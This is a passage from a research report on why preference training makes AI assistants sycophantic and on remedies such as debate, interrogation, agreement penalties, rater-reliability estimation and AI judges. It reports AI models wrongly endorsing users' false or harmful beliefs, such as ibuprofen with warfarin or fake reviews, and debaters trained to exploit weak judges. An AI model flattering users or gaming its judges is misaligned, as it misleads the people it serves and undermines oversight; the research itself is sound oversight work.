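A critic may also examine the wrong part of a conversation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, but did not improve it on tasks that involved judging whether an AI was being deceptive. In those tasks, the smaller questions covered the surface content, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A critic of medical advice could similarly check the dose and the layout but not whether the man's theory is true, unless the developer told it to check the theory first.

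The same researchers tried showing raters the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The improvement was statistically significant only on questions the model had answered correctly, where raters gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. A developer who shows raters critiques of both responses should therefore vary the order of the critiques.

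Xu and colleagues found that untrained people could add little to GPT-5-mini's accuracy overall. The model answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, while a majority of unaided raters was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the raters were right on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between their answers based on confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers note that experts might have done much better.

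### One adviser or two

Researchers often study a setup called consultancy, which closely resembles wrong agreement. A single adviser argues for an answer, and a judge decides whether to believe it. The experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time. In those sessions the judge hears a fluent case for something false and nobody contradicts it, much as the man on warfarin would if he received only the agreeing response.

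In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Early experiments gave the advisers a story that the judge could not read in full. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. Dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. With AI debaters and advisers, debate did no better than a single adviser (78% compared with 80%). The AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence from the story, and a lone AI adviser was much less convincing than a person when arguing for the wrong answer.

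A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported a clearer advantage for AI debate. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the correct answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Mistakes in consultancies most often happened because the judge failed to draw out the key evidence.

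Judges in those experiments had little reason to care how a story ended. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They judged specific claims about the disease before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o, either as a single adviser or as two debaters. The single adviser's position was sometimes the judge's own and sometimes not, so the consultancy sessions fall into the four combinations from the first section of this report:

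| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted agreement | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Unwarranted pushback | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Wrong agreement | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Correction | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |

When judges held a false belief, about three quarters ended up with the right answer if the adviser corrected them, compared with fewer than a fifth if it endorsed the belief. But when the adviser wrongly disagreed with judges who were right, half of them abandoned the correct answer. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 73% of sessions. They changed their answer about 60% of the time when the adviser disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggers resistance. The judges seem to have been too easily led, whether the adviser was right or wrong.

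Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. Much of debate's advantage came from judges who were already right keeping their answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. A third of the judges who began wrong and were at least 70% sure changed to the right answer after a debate. A user-rater as certain as the man on warfarin could easily read both sides and still keep his theory.

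In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with stronger debaters and less familiar subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each subject, and each person judged only one session. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

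The rise is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with groups of that size the gap between the two final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. More confident judges were right more often. Among all the judges who read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% were right. About 28% of them were at least 85% confident, and 75% of that group were right. A developer could give these confident judgements more weight.

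### What a debate would add to a preference pair

A rater who compares a response that wrongly agrees with the user and one that corrects the user already sees both sides of the argument, as raters did in Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment. A debate would also show her how each side replies to the other, which is the evidence Goldman thought a novice could use.

In the warfarin case, one debater might argue that ibuprofen is safe because it acts on inflammation and not clotting. The other could reply that a drug can do both, and quote the leaflet's warning about bleeding. The first debater would then have to explain the warning away. If it just repeated that ibuprofen acts on inflammation, the rater could see that it hadn't answered. A reply that ibuprofen inhibits COX-1 and so reduces thromboxane A2 would have been just as correct, but it would have left the rater comparing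 two confident claims she couldn't check. Debate exposes a wrong agreement only when the opponent knows the correction and can tie it to something a novice can check.

In the experiment at Google DeepMind, raters read two outputs of the fact-checker that argued for opposite verdicts. This didn't lead them to over-rely on the checker, but it didn't make them more accurate either. Each side had one turn and couldn't answer the other, so the test gives little evidence about whether replies help. It does suggest that adding a second fluent argument isn't enough to make raters more accurate.

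Debaters also need to know the subject. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge. A current assistant probably meets that condition for questions about warfarin. It may not meet it for a new drug or a local by-law, and then the debater on the correct side would have little to say.

Replacing the human judge with an AI one would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false general belief about the subject, reading the debates lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. An AI judge that had learned to share users' beliefs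 might also become less accurate after reading a debate.

Training debaters to win is another risk. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In a separate study, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than a standard form of AI feedback did. Neither result shows how well untrained human raters would judge debaters that had practised on similar people.

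### Letting the rater question the model

A rater could also question an assistant directly. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this by having non-experts discuss difficult questions with an unreliable language model. This kind of test is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of experts, whose answers are used to check the non-experts' answers. The participants did better with the model than either they or the model did alone.

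Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and proposed a less impressive explanation for part of this success. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though they may have been discussing harder questions. Participants may have done well simply by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. If this explanation is right, they were not detecting the model's mistakes, and a rater who used the same strategy would accept an AI's agreement with a mistaken user whenever she didn't know the answer herself.

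In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each from medicine, law and Lojban. GPT-3.5 was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they questioned the model, still below its 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them less deferential. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave the model's preferred answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

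Participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations despite the model's initial mistake. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, combined its answers to different questions, or both. In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues caution that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

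It might work well against sycophancy, though, because a sycophantic assistant's answer depends on what the user believes. The rater could open a new conversation and ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, without mentioning the man's theory. If the assistant warns the rater but reassures the man, she can spot the contradiction without knowing any pharmacology. She could ask about the woman's paracetamol in the same way, and a consistent answer would count in favour of agreeing with the woman. A developer could also automate the comparison and show the rater both answers.

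This check fails if the assistant treats the myth as true, because it would give the same false answer both times. The rater would then need a source outside the assistant, such as the leaflet.

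## Fourth view: correct the ratings or the reward afterwards

Under the first three views, developers try to get better judgements from raters, but each approach would leave some bad ones, so some bias towards agreement may be impossible to remove at source. A developer who can measure that bias can subtract it, just as a shopkeeper whose scales always read 20 grams heavy can take 20 grams off each reading. The correction would apply to ratings the developer has already paid for, and it would work whether raters chose the agreeing response because they didn't know the answer or because they liked being agreed with.

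Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) state this view most exactly in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They work out when training makes a model wrongly agree with users more often than the starting model did, and calculate the smallest change to the reward that would prevent the increase.

### How training enlarges a small lead

Take a prompt where the user is wrong, and sort the starting model's possible responses into those that agree with him and those that correct him. Under the ideal solution from the first section, training changes the odds of a wrong agreement like this:

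new odds = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

M is the average of exp(s × r) over the responses of one kind, where r is a response's reward and s is the optimisation strength, which measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The strength s is the inverse of β in the first section, so a strength of 5 is the same as a β of 0.2. Wrong agreement becomes more common exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). When s is small enough, the average rewards determine which M is larger, so wrong agreement becomes more common if the reward gap is positive.

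The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects him. Comparing two corrections shows which one raters prefer, but not how either compares with agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward gap is therefore the average lead in mixed pairs.

In an earlier example, the correction won 41% of the votes. Suppose all agreeing responses have the same reward, and so do all corrections. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(59/41), or about 0.36. Suppose the starting model wrongly agrees with the man 30% of the time. At a strength of 5, training on this fairly small bias among raters multiplies the odds of wrong agreement by about 6.2, so the model now agrees with him about 73% of the time.

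The damage also depends on how often the starting model wrongly agreed with the man. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 6%. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident in the correct answer whatever the user believes.

### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

Real responses vary in quality, so the number of comparisons that agreeing responses win can be a poor guide to what training will do. In each of the table's three invented cases, the starting model wrongly agrees 30% of the time, agreeing responses win most mixed pairs, and the optimisation strength is 5.

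| Starting model's responses | Agreement wins | Reward gap | Wrong agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation within either kind | 59% | +0.36 | 73% |
| One agreeing response in ten is so fawning that it wins 1% of the time, and the rest win 60% | 54% | −0.09 | 75% |
| One correction in ten is so good that it wins 73% of the time, and the rest win 41% | 56% | +0.23 | 3% |

In the second case, the fawning responses score so badly that agreement has a lower average reward than correction, so very gentle training would make wrong agreement slightly rarer. Under stronger training, the model stops giving fawning responses but keeps giving the agreeing ones that raters like, and wrong agreement becomes more common. In the third case, agreement has the higher average reward, but strong training shifts the model towards the few excellent corrections.

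Shapira and colleagues prove in general that agreement can win nearly all the comparisons and still earn less reward on average, and that a few corrections with very high rewards can reverse the direction of training as it gets stronger. This suggests that a developer might gain more by making a few corrections outstanding than by making all of them slightly better. But real training may fail to find rare responses that the ideal solution would favour.

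Raters' choices may also not fit a single reward scale. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which raters' choices imply an average lead of 0.32 for agreement, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They show that this reversal cannot happen when the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs. A developer should therefore measure the gap between agreement and correction in the finished reward model as well as in the votes.

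### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on quiz questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to test sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the AI's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They scored all of them with public reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the AI's answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, which fits the earlier finding that crowdworkers usually preferred corrections to misconceptions. The larger reward models gave agreeing responses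 the higher average score about as often as the smaller ones did.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N sampling with a different language model. Drawing more responses made the selected one more likely to agree wrongly on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less likely to on the other prompts. This matches the theory, but some match was likely because the same reward model scored the responses in both stages. The language model also agreed wrongly more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

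The 30 to 40% figure may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or assertively, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Not all of their prompts involve a clearly mistaken user. In one published example, the user asks for the AI's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small, and commercial developers often use much larger ones trained on private data, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a commercial reward model favours agreement.

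### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every response that agrees with a user who is wrong. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing wrong agreement is

penalty = (1/s) × ln[M(agree) / M(correct)]

or zero if this is negative. In the first case in the table, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.36, and subtracting it returns wrong agreement to exactly 30%. The second case needs a penalty of about 0.38, even though its reward gap is negative, and the third needs none.

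The penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every agreeing response and changes nothing else. Training therefore still favours better corrections over worse ones, and the man may get a kinder and clearer correction than the starting model would have written. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree wrongly no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary training would have produced.

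But restoring the starting rate is a modest goal, because a model that wrongly reassures three in ten people about a dangerous drug combination is still a bad adviser. In this example, a developer could reduce wrong agreement to 10% by raising the penalty to about 0.63. A developer who knows the user is wrong could go further and record the correction as the winner of every mixed pair, whatever the raters chose.

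Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy when selecting the best of several responses. That result supports the general idea of penalizing agreement, but it doesn't show whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than a cruder penalty would.

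The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A developer could use another language model, or a simple classifier applied to the assistant's internal activity. But a response can endorse the man's theory without telling him he is right, for example by going straight to the dosing schedule. If the detector misses such responses, training will favour them, because they earn the reward for agreeing without the penalty. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that training against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors.

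### Someone has to know that the user is wrong

The main objection is that the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so someone must already know whether the user is wrong. In the warfarin case, the developer needs the same fact that the rater lacked. The developer can use the mathematics to calculate the size of the correction, but not to identify which prompts need it.

A developer might try to avoid this by penalising agreement on every prompt, which has the same effect as the bonus for disagreeing in the first section. Suppose the woman who rightly prefers paracetamol starts with a 10% chance of unwarranted pushback, and the raters favour agreement by the same 0.36 in her case. The effect on the two patients would be:

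| Penalty on all agreement | Wrong agreement with the man | Unwarranted pushback to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 2% |
| 0.36 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.63 | 10% | 30% |

The middle row shows that a blanket penalty can sometimes help. The starting model already disagreed with the man more often than with the woman, and the raters' bias had hidden much of that difference. A penalty of 0.36 cancels the bias and returns the model to its original judgement. If these two patients represent all users, this penalty reduces total errors when more than about 16% of users are wrong. Raising it to 0.63 reduces errors further only if more than half are wrong.

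In practice, the bias wouldn't be the same for both patients. Raters who know about paracetamol would vote for agreeing with the woman, so agreement would win by a larger margin in her case than in the man's, and a developer would have to measure both margins.

A partly reliable detector of false claims would do better than a blanket penalty. Suppose it flags 80% of prompts in which the user is wrong and 5% of those in which the user is right, and the developer applies the 0.36 penalty only to flagged prompts. Wrong agreement falls from 73% to about 39%, while unwarranted pushback stays at about 2%. But such a detector could also help to judge the responses, so the developer might not need raters to judge the facts.

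### Training on prompts with known answers

A developer can avoid needing a detector by building prompts around facts it has already established. It could take a statement from a pharmacology reference, write one prompt where the user states it correctly and another where the user states the opposite, and reward the assistant for agreeing with the first user and correcting the second. These known-answer items would then train the assistant as well as test raters. Including both users matters because if every user in the training set were wrong, the assistant would learn to disagree.

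The developer can write only a limited number of these known-answer prompts, so their value depends on whether what the assistant learns from them carries over to other prompts. In the warfarin case, the assistant probably knows about the interaction already, so it only has to learn to give the same facts whatever the user believes. That habit could plausibly spread from questions about carrots and night vision to questions about drug interactions. It wouldn't help where the assistant doesn't know the answer or where experts disagree.

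The reward model could also learn to recognise known-answer prompts and fail to apply what they teach to other prompts. Known-answer prompts tend to concern famous myths and read like quiz questions. As with expert votes, they might need to supply only a sixth of the mixed pairs for corrections to win half overall, but that helps only if the reward model treats them like other prompts. If it can distinguish them, it could favour corrections on quiz questions and keep favouring agreement with patients. To check for this, a developer should leave whole subjects out of the training set and test the assistant on them, with users who are right and users who are wrong.

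Legal research offers a partial analogy. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. They created six sets of documents for each question, three with the passage among irrelevant ones and three without it. Four language models answered every version, and another model labelled the answers. The researchers preferred answers that were correct, complete and faithful to the evidence when the documents contained it, and responses that declined to answer when they didn't. This produced 1,220 preference pairs.

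Models trained mainly on these pairs also became better at judging answers about American law, with accuracy rising by 16.2 percentage points on a benchmark about housing statutes. Victorian criminal law contains no American housing rules, so the models must have learned something more general, presumably how to compare an answer with the documents. That is encouraging for an assistant that has the warfarin leaflet. But the experiment involved no mistaken user, so it did not test whether a model that learns to follow a document also learns to contradict a person.

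Franzone and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on how they built the pairs. Most models tended to favour shorter responses before this training, and balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses improved the results substantially. Pairs about sycophancy could create the opposite bias, because correcting a user usually takes more explanation than agreeing. A reward model trained on carelessly built pairs might learn to favour longer responses while appearing to have learned to favour true ones.

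### Estimating which raters are reliable

The corrections so far change the reward. A developer could instead correct the ratings, by giving more weight to raters who seem to know what they are doing. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to do this without any known answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their method as estimating each rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label when a particular label is correct. A typical version works like this:

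1. Take the majority's choice on each item as a first guess at the correct label.
2. Compare each rater's choices with these guesses to estimate her error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so one rater of the first kind can outvote five of the second.

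Dawid and Skene's method works well when enough of the raters are reliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with twelve raters: five experts, five mediocre raters and two adversarial ones who were worse than chance. With three ratings per item, majority voting scored 0.812 and Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.882. The advantage grew when raters made more mistakes on one kind of item than on the other. That could be useful here, because many raters probably judge well when the user is right and badly when he is wrong.

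But the method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) defines this to mean that, once the correct label is fixed, one rater's error doesn't help predict another's. A shared misconception breaks this condition, because everyone who believes that drugs with different mechanisms can't interact will make the same mistake about the man. An accuracy guarantee quoted in *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on a system for producing training labels, also requires raters to be right more than half the time on average.

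Suppose a pharmacist and four untrained raters judge pairs like the warfarin one. The pharmacist picks the correction 95% of the time, and each of the others picks the wrong agreement 90% of the time. The majority is almost always wrong, so the method estimates that the pharmacist is right only about 5% of the time. It then gives her a negative weight, so each vote she casts for a correction counts as evidence against it, and the developer would do better to ignore the weights.

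Good raters can look bad even if most of the workforce is competent. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a very reliable rater who shares items with five others, three of whom are very unreliable. Her disagreements with those three make her look unreliable too. A few known-answer items in each subject would protect her, because the developer could check her ratings against the correct answers instead of her colleagues' ratings.

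### Using the model's own knowledge

Dawid and Skene's method also needs several ratings of each item, and many preference pairs have only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating reliability while they train the language model itself. They treat each label from a rater as a mixture:

P(label) = e × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − e)/K

Here e is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of possible labels. A rater with an e near 1 pulls the model towards her labels, while one with an e near 0 counts as guessing and has little influence. Training adjusts the model and the raters' expertise values together, using only the labels and a record of who gave them.

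Ghiasvand and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled as personal attacks or not. They chose the 150 workers who agreed most with the established answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, their method raised the trained model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels, accuracy reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for majority voting. On a dataset whose raters were about equally good, their method made almost no difference.

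*REALM* also simulated a group in which one rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a majority vote on all five sets of questions, because the two unreliable raters pulled it towards the wrong answers. *REALM* did better than both on every set. One set offered only two answers per question, so the two unreliable raters usually chose the same wrong answer, much as raters who share a misconception would. On that set, *REALM* reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 39.3% for majority voting and 35.1% for Dawid and Skene's method.

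The ratings alone can't explain this success, which seems to contradict the idea that such methods fail when most raters share an error. On a two-way choice, treating the two bad raters as experts fits the labels better than treating the good one as the expert. The starting model probably made the difference, because it already leaned towards the right answers and so could fit the good rater's labels more easily. The success also depended on how quickly the expertise values adjusted. In related runs on the same questions, when the researchers let these values adjust more slowly, the model learned the bad labels first and its accuracy stayed around 40%, which is worse than guessing.

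A reward model built on an assistant that has learned about warfarin might identify the knowledgeable raters in the same way. But if the assistant had already learned to favour agreement, the reward model could wrongly identify the raters who agree with users as the experts. Preference pairs are also difficult because they are two-way choices. On the two-answer questions, *REALM* ranked the good rater first but estimated her expertise at only 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested models that choose from a fixed list of labels, not reward models, and their basic method gives each rater a single value. A pharmacist would need a high value for medicine and a lower one for contract law, which their extended version allows if the developer sorts the prompts by subject.

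### Replacing the raters with an AI judge

If the knowledge has to come from a model anyway, a developer could replace the raters with an AI judge. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which wouldn't inherit raters' biases directly. But an AI judge may have learned some of the crowd's preferences, as Jha suspected, and its instructions can introduce their own bias.

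Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of those instructions. They began with 3,602 values that earlier researchers had found in conversations between people and AI, and selected 20 that seemed especially likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then had Claude Opus write rubrics for judging responses by each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded sycophantic responses. The one for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

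For each value, one rubric emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite. The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and then tested the copies on 3,328 messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. The messages included factual claims, moral claims and users' opinions of themselves.

| Rubric used in training | Average rate of inappropriate agreement |
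|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between the paired rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points and went in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended. This resembles the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe, except that the source is a rubric rather than raters' bias.

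The effect is small compared with the 37.89% of cases in which the model agreed inappropriately after training with a neutral rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the values most likely to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. They used one small model and one training method, so the experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how much it does so in commercial assistants.

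A developer can at least read a rubric more easily than a rater's reasons. Anyone looking for causes of sycophancy would notice the instruction to avoid contentious corrections and could replace it with one that asks for accurate and kind corrections. The developer could then test the judge on prompts with known answers, including the woman's question about paracetamol, to see whether the new wording makes it disagree too often.

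## Do raters err from ignorance or from a liking for agreement?

A rater might choose the wrong response for the man on warfarin because she doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous for him. Or she might know the danger and choose it anyway because it is nicer to him. If raters mostly err from ignorance, a developer should hire experts or give ordinary raters better tools. If they mostly err because they like agreement, experts may like it too, so the developer should change the instructions or stop relying on users to judge their own conversations.

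### Three causes of the same vote

Raters can err for three reasons, and the first two are forms of ignorance. A rater may not know the answer and choose by tone and detail. She may share the user's false belief, so a response that agrees with it looks accurate to her. Or she may know that the user is wrong and favour the kinder response anyway.

Any of these could explain why the correction won 41% of the votes in the earlier example, and the preference pairs would look the same. But the remedies would work very differently. The table below assumes that a truth-first rule makes raters who know the answer choose the correction 95% of the time, and that experts like kindness as much as anyone else.

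| Why raters choose the wrong agreement | Correction's share now | With a truth-first rule | With experts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know the answer | 41% | 41% | 95% | 95% |
| They share the man's belief | 41% | 41% | 95% | 95% |
| They know better but prefer the kinder response | 41% | 95% | 41% | 95% |

The first two causes call for different kinds of help. A rater with no opinion can read the warfarin leaflet and follow it, but one who believes the man's theory may find a reason to dismiss its warning. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, most judges who were confident in a wrong answer kept it.

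More than one of these causes can affect the same person. The man wants his back to stop hurting, which gives him a reason to find his own theory convincing.

### What predicted raters' choices

Sharma and colleagues looked for the qualities that raters reward in 15,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic built from its crowdworkers' conversations in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted:

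P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. This simple model predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate sample. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

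Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred. Raters also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the analysis without parts of the data, and then without individual features, matching the user remained among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive.

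Because the weights add, the effects of agreement and truth can nearly cancel out when they favor different responses. If agreeing with the user by itself raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and being more truthful by itself raised it to 55%, the weights would be about 0.24 and 0.20. A response that agreed with the user but was less truthful than its rival would then win about 51% of the time.

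The effect of matching the user may reflect a liking for agreement. A warm manner shouldn't account for it, because GPT-4 scored friendliness, politeness and empathy separately. But the question put to GPT-4 covered preferences as well as beliefs, so part of the effect may come from responses that aren't sycophantic, such as those that follow a user's stated preference for vegetarian food.

The model also has no separate weight for matching users who are wrong. If most users are right, a rater who cares only about truth will usually favour agreement. The truthfulness feature should account for that, but GPT-4 judged truth without reference answers and must have missed some errors. The weight for matching the user would then include some of the raters' preference for truth. The researchers checked the labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, which is good evidence against careless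 labelling but weaker evidence against mistakes that GPT-4 and Claude 2 would both make.

### Agreement when the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether the user's claims were valid and to rate each response on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader assessed about 41,800 examples from three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on the responses. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the user. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, people in five countries chose among four responses.

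| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

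Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, the margins rose to 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. In the same three datasets, the preferred response was only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points more likely than its rival to contain wrong agreement, and 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points less likely to contain unwarranted pushback.

In each dataset, raters' choices favoured avoiding unwarranted pushback at least as much as they favoured wrong agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reward flattery regardless of the facts. The data could still do harm, because a false reassurance about warfarin can do far more damage than a needless warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

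### When the user is wrong about right and wrong

The three datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals and relationships. On these claims, raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Chatbot Arena was the only one of the three in which the margin in favour of more agreeable responses was larger for these claims than for valid factual claims.

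In one example the researchers used to check their grader, a tenant's landlord ignored black mould for six months, and her daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. A rater needs no professional training to see that she is proposing fake reviews. If he still prefers a response that supports the plan, he probably shares her anger or finds the supportive response kinder, and experts in landlord and tenant law might well feel the same.

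In Chatbot Arena, the rater is the person with the grievance, so ignorance and a liking for agreement are both likely explanations. What users want also seems to matter. When users made an invalid claim of any kind but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5 points. People who ask for correction may value it, but they may also be less attached to the belief.

The 23.4 points should be read with some caution, because the researchers gave each conversation the worst validity label of any claim in it and could count one conversation under several subjects. A conversation with a reasonable moral complaint and a false factual claim may therefore have been counted among the invalid moral claims, and ignorance of the fact could explain the vote.

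Another problem is that the agreeability scale counts a soft challenge as more agreeable than a strong one, even though both tell the user that he is wrong. Some of the 23.4 points could therefore come from users who accepted a correction but preferred the gentler version. The direct count of wrong agreements avoids this problem, but the researchers published it only for each dataset as a whole.

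An AI also decided which moral claims were invalid. In a test on 299 responses, it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the AI flagged wrong agreement and the majority did not. On real preference pairs, three different AI graders flagged between 30.6% and 42.1% of responses as wrong agreement. Any two graders gave the same answer about which response was more agreeable, or whether the two responses tied, only 54 to 61% of the time. The overall margins stayed positive with all three graders, but the researchers did not report the same check for moral claims.

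People find such judgements difficult too. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), five researchers labelled 300 responses, with three of them labelling each response. Pairs of labellers agreed 75.2% of the time about whether a response endorsed the user's conduct, and GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time. The labellers were judging what each response implied, which is presumably easier than deciding whether the user's moral claim was valid.

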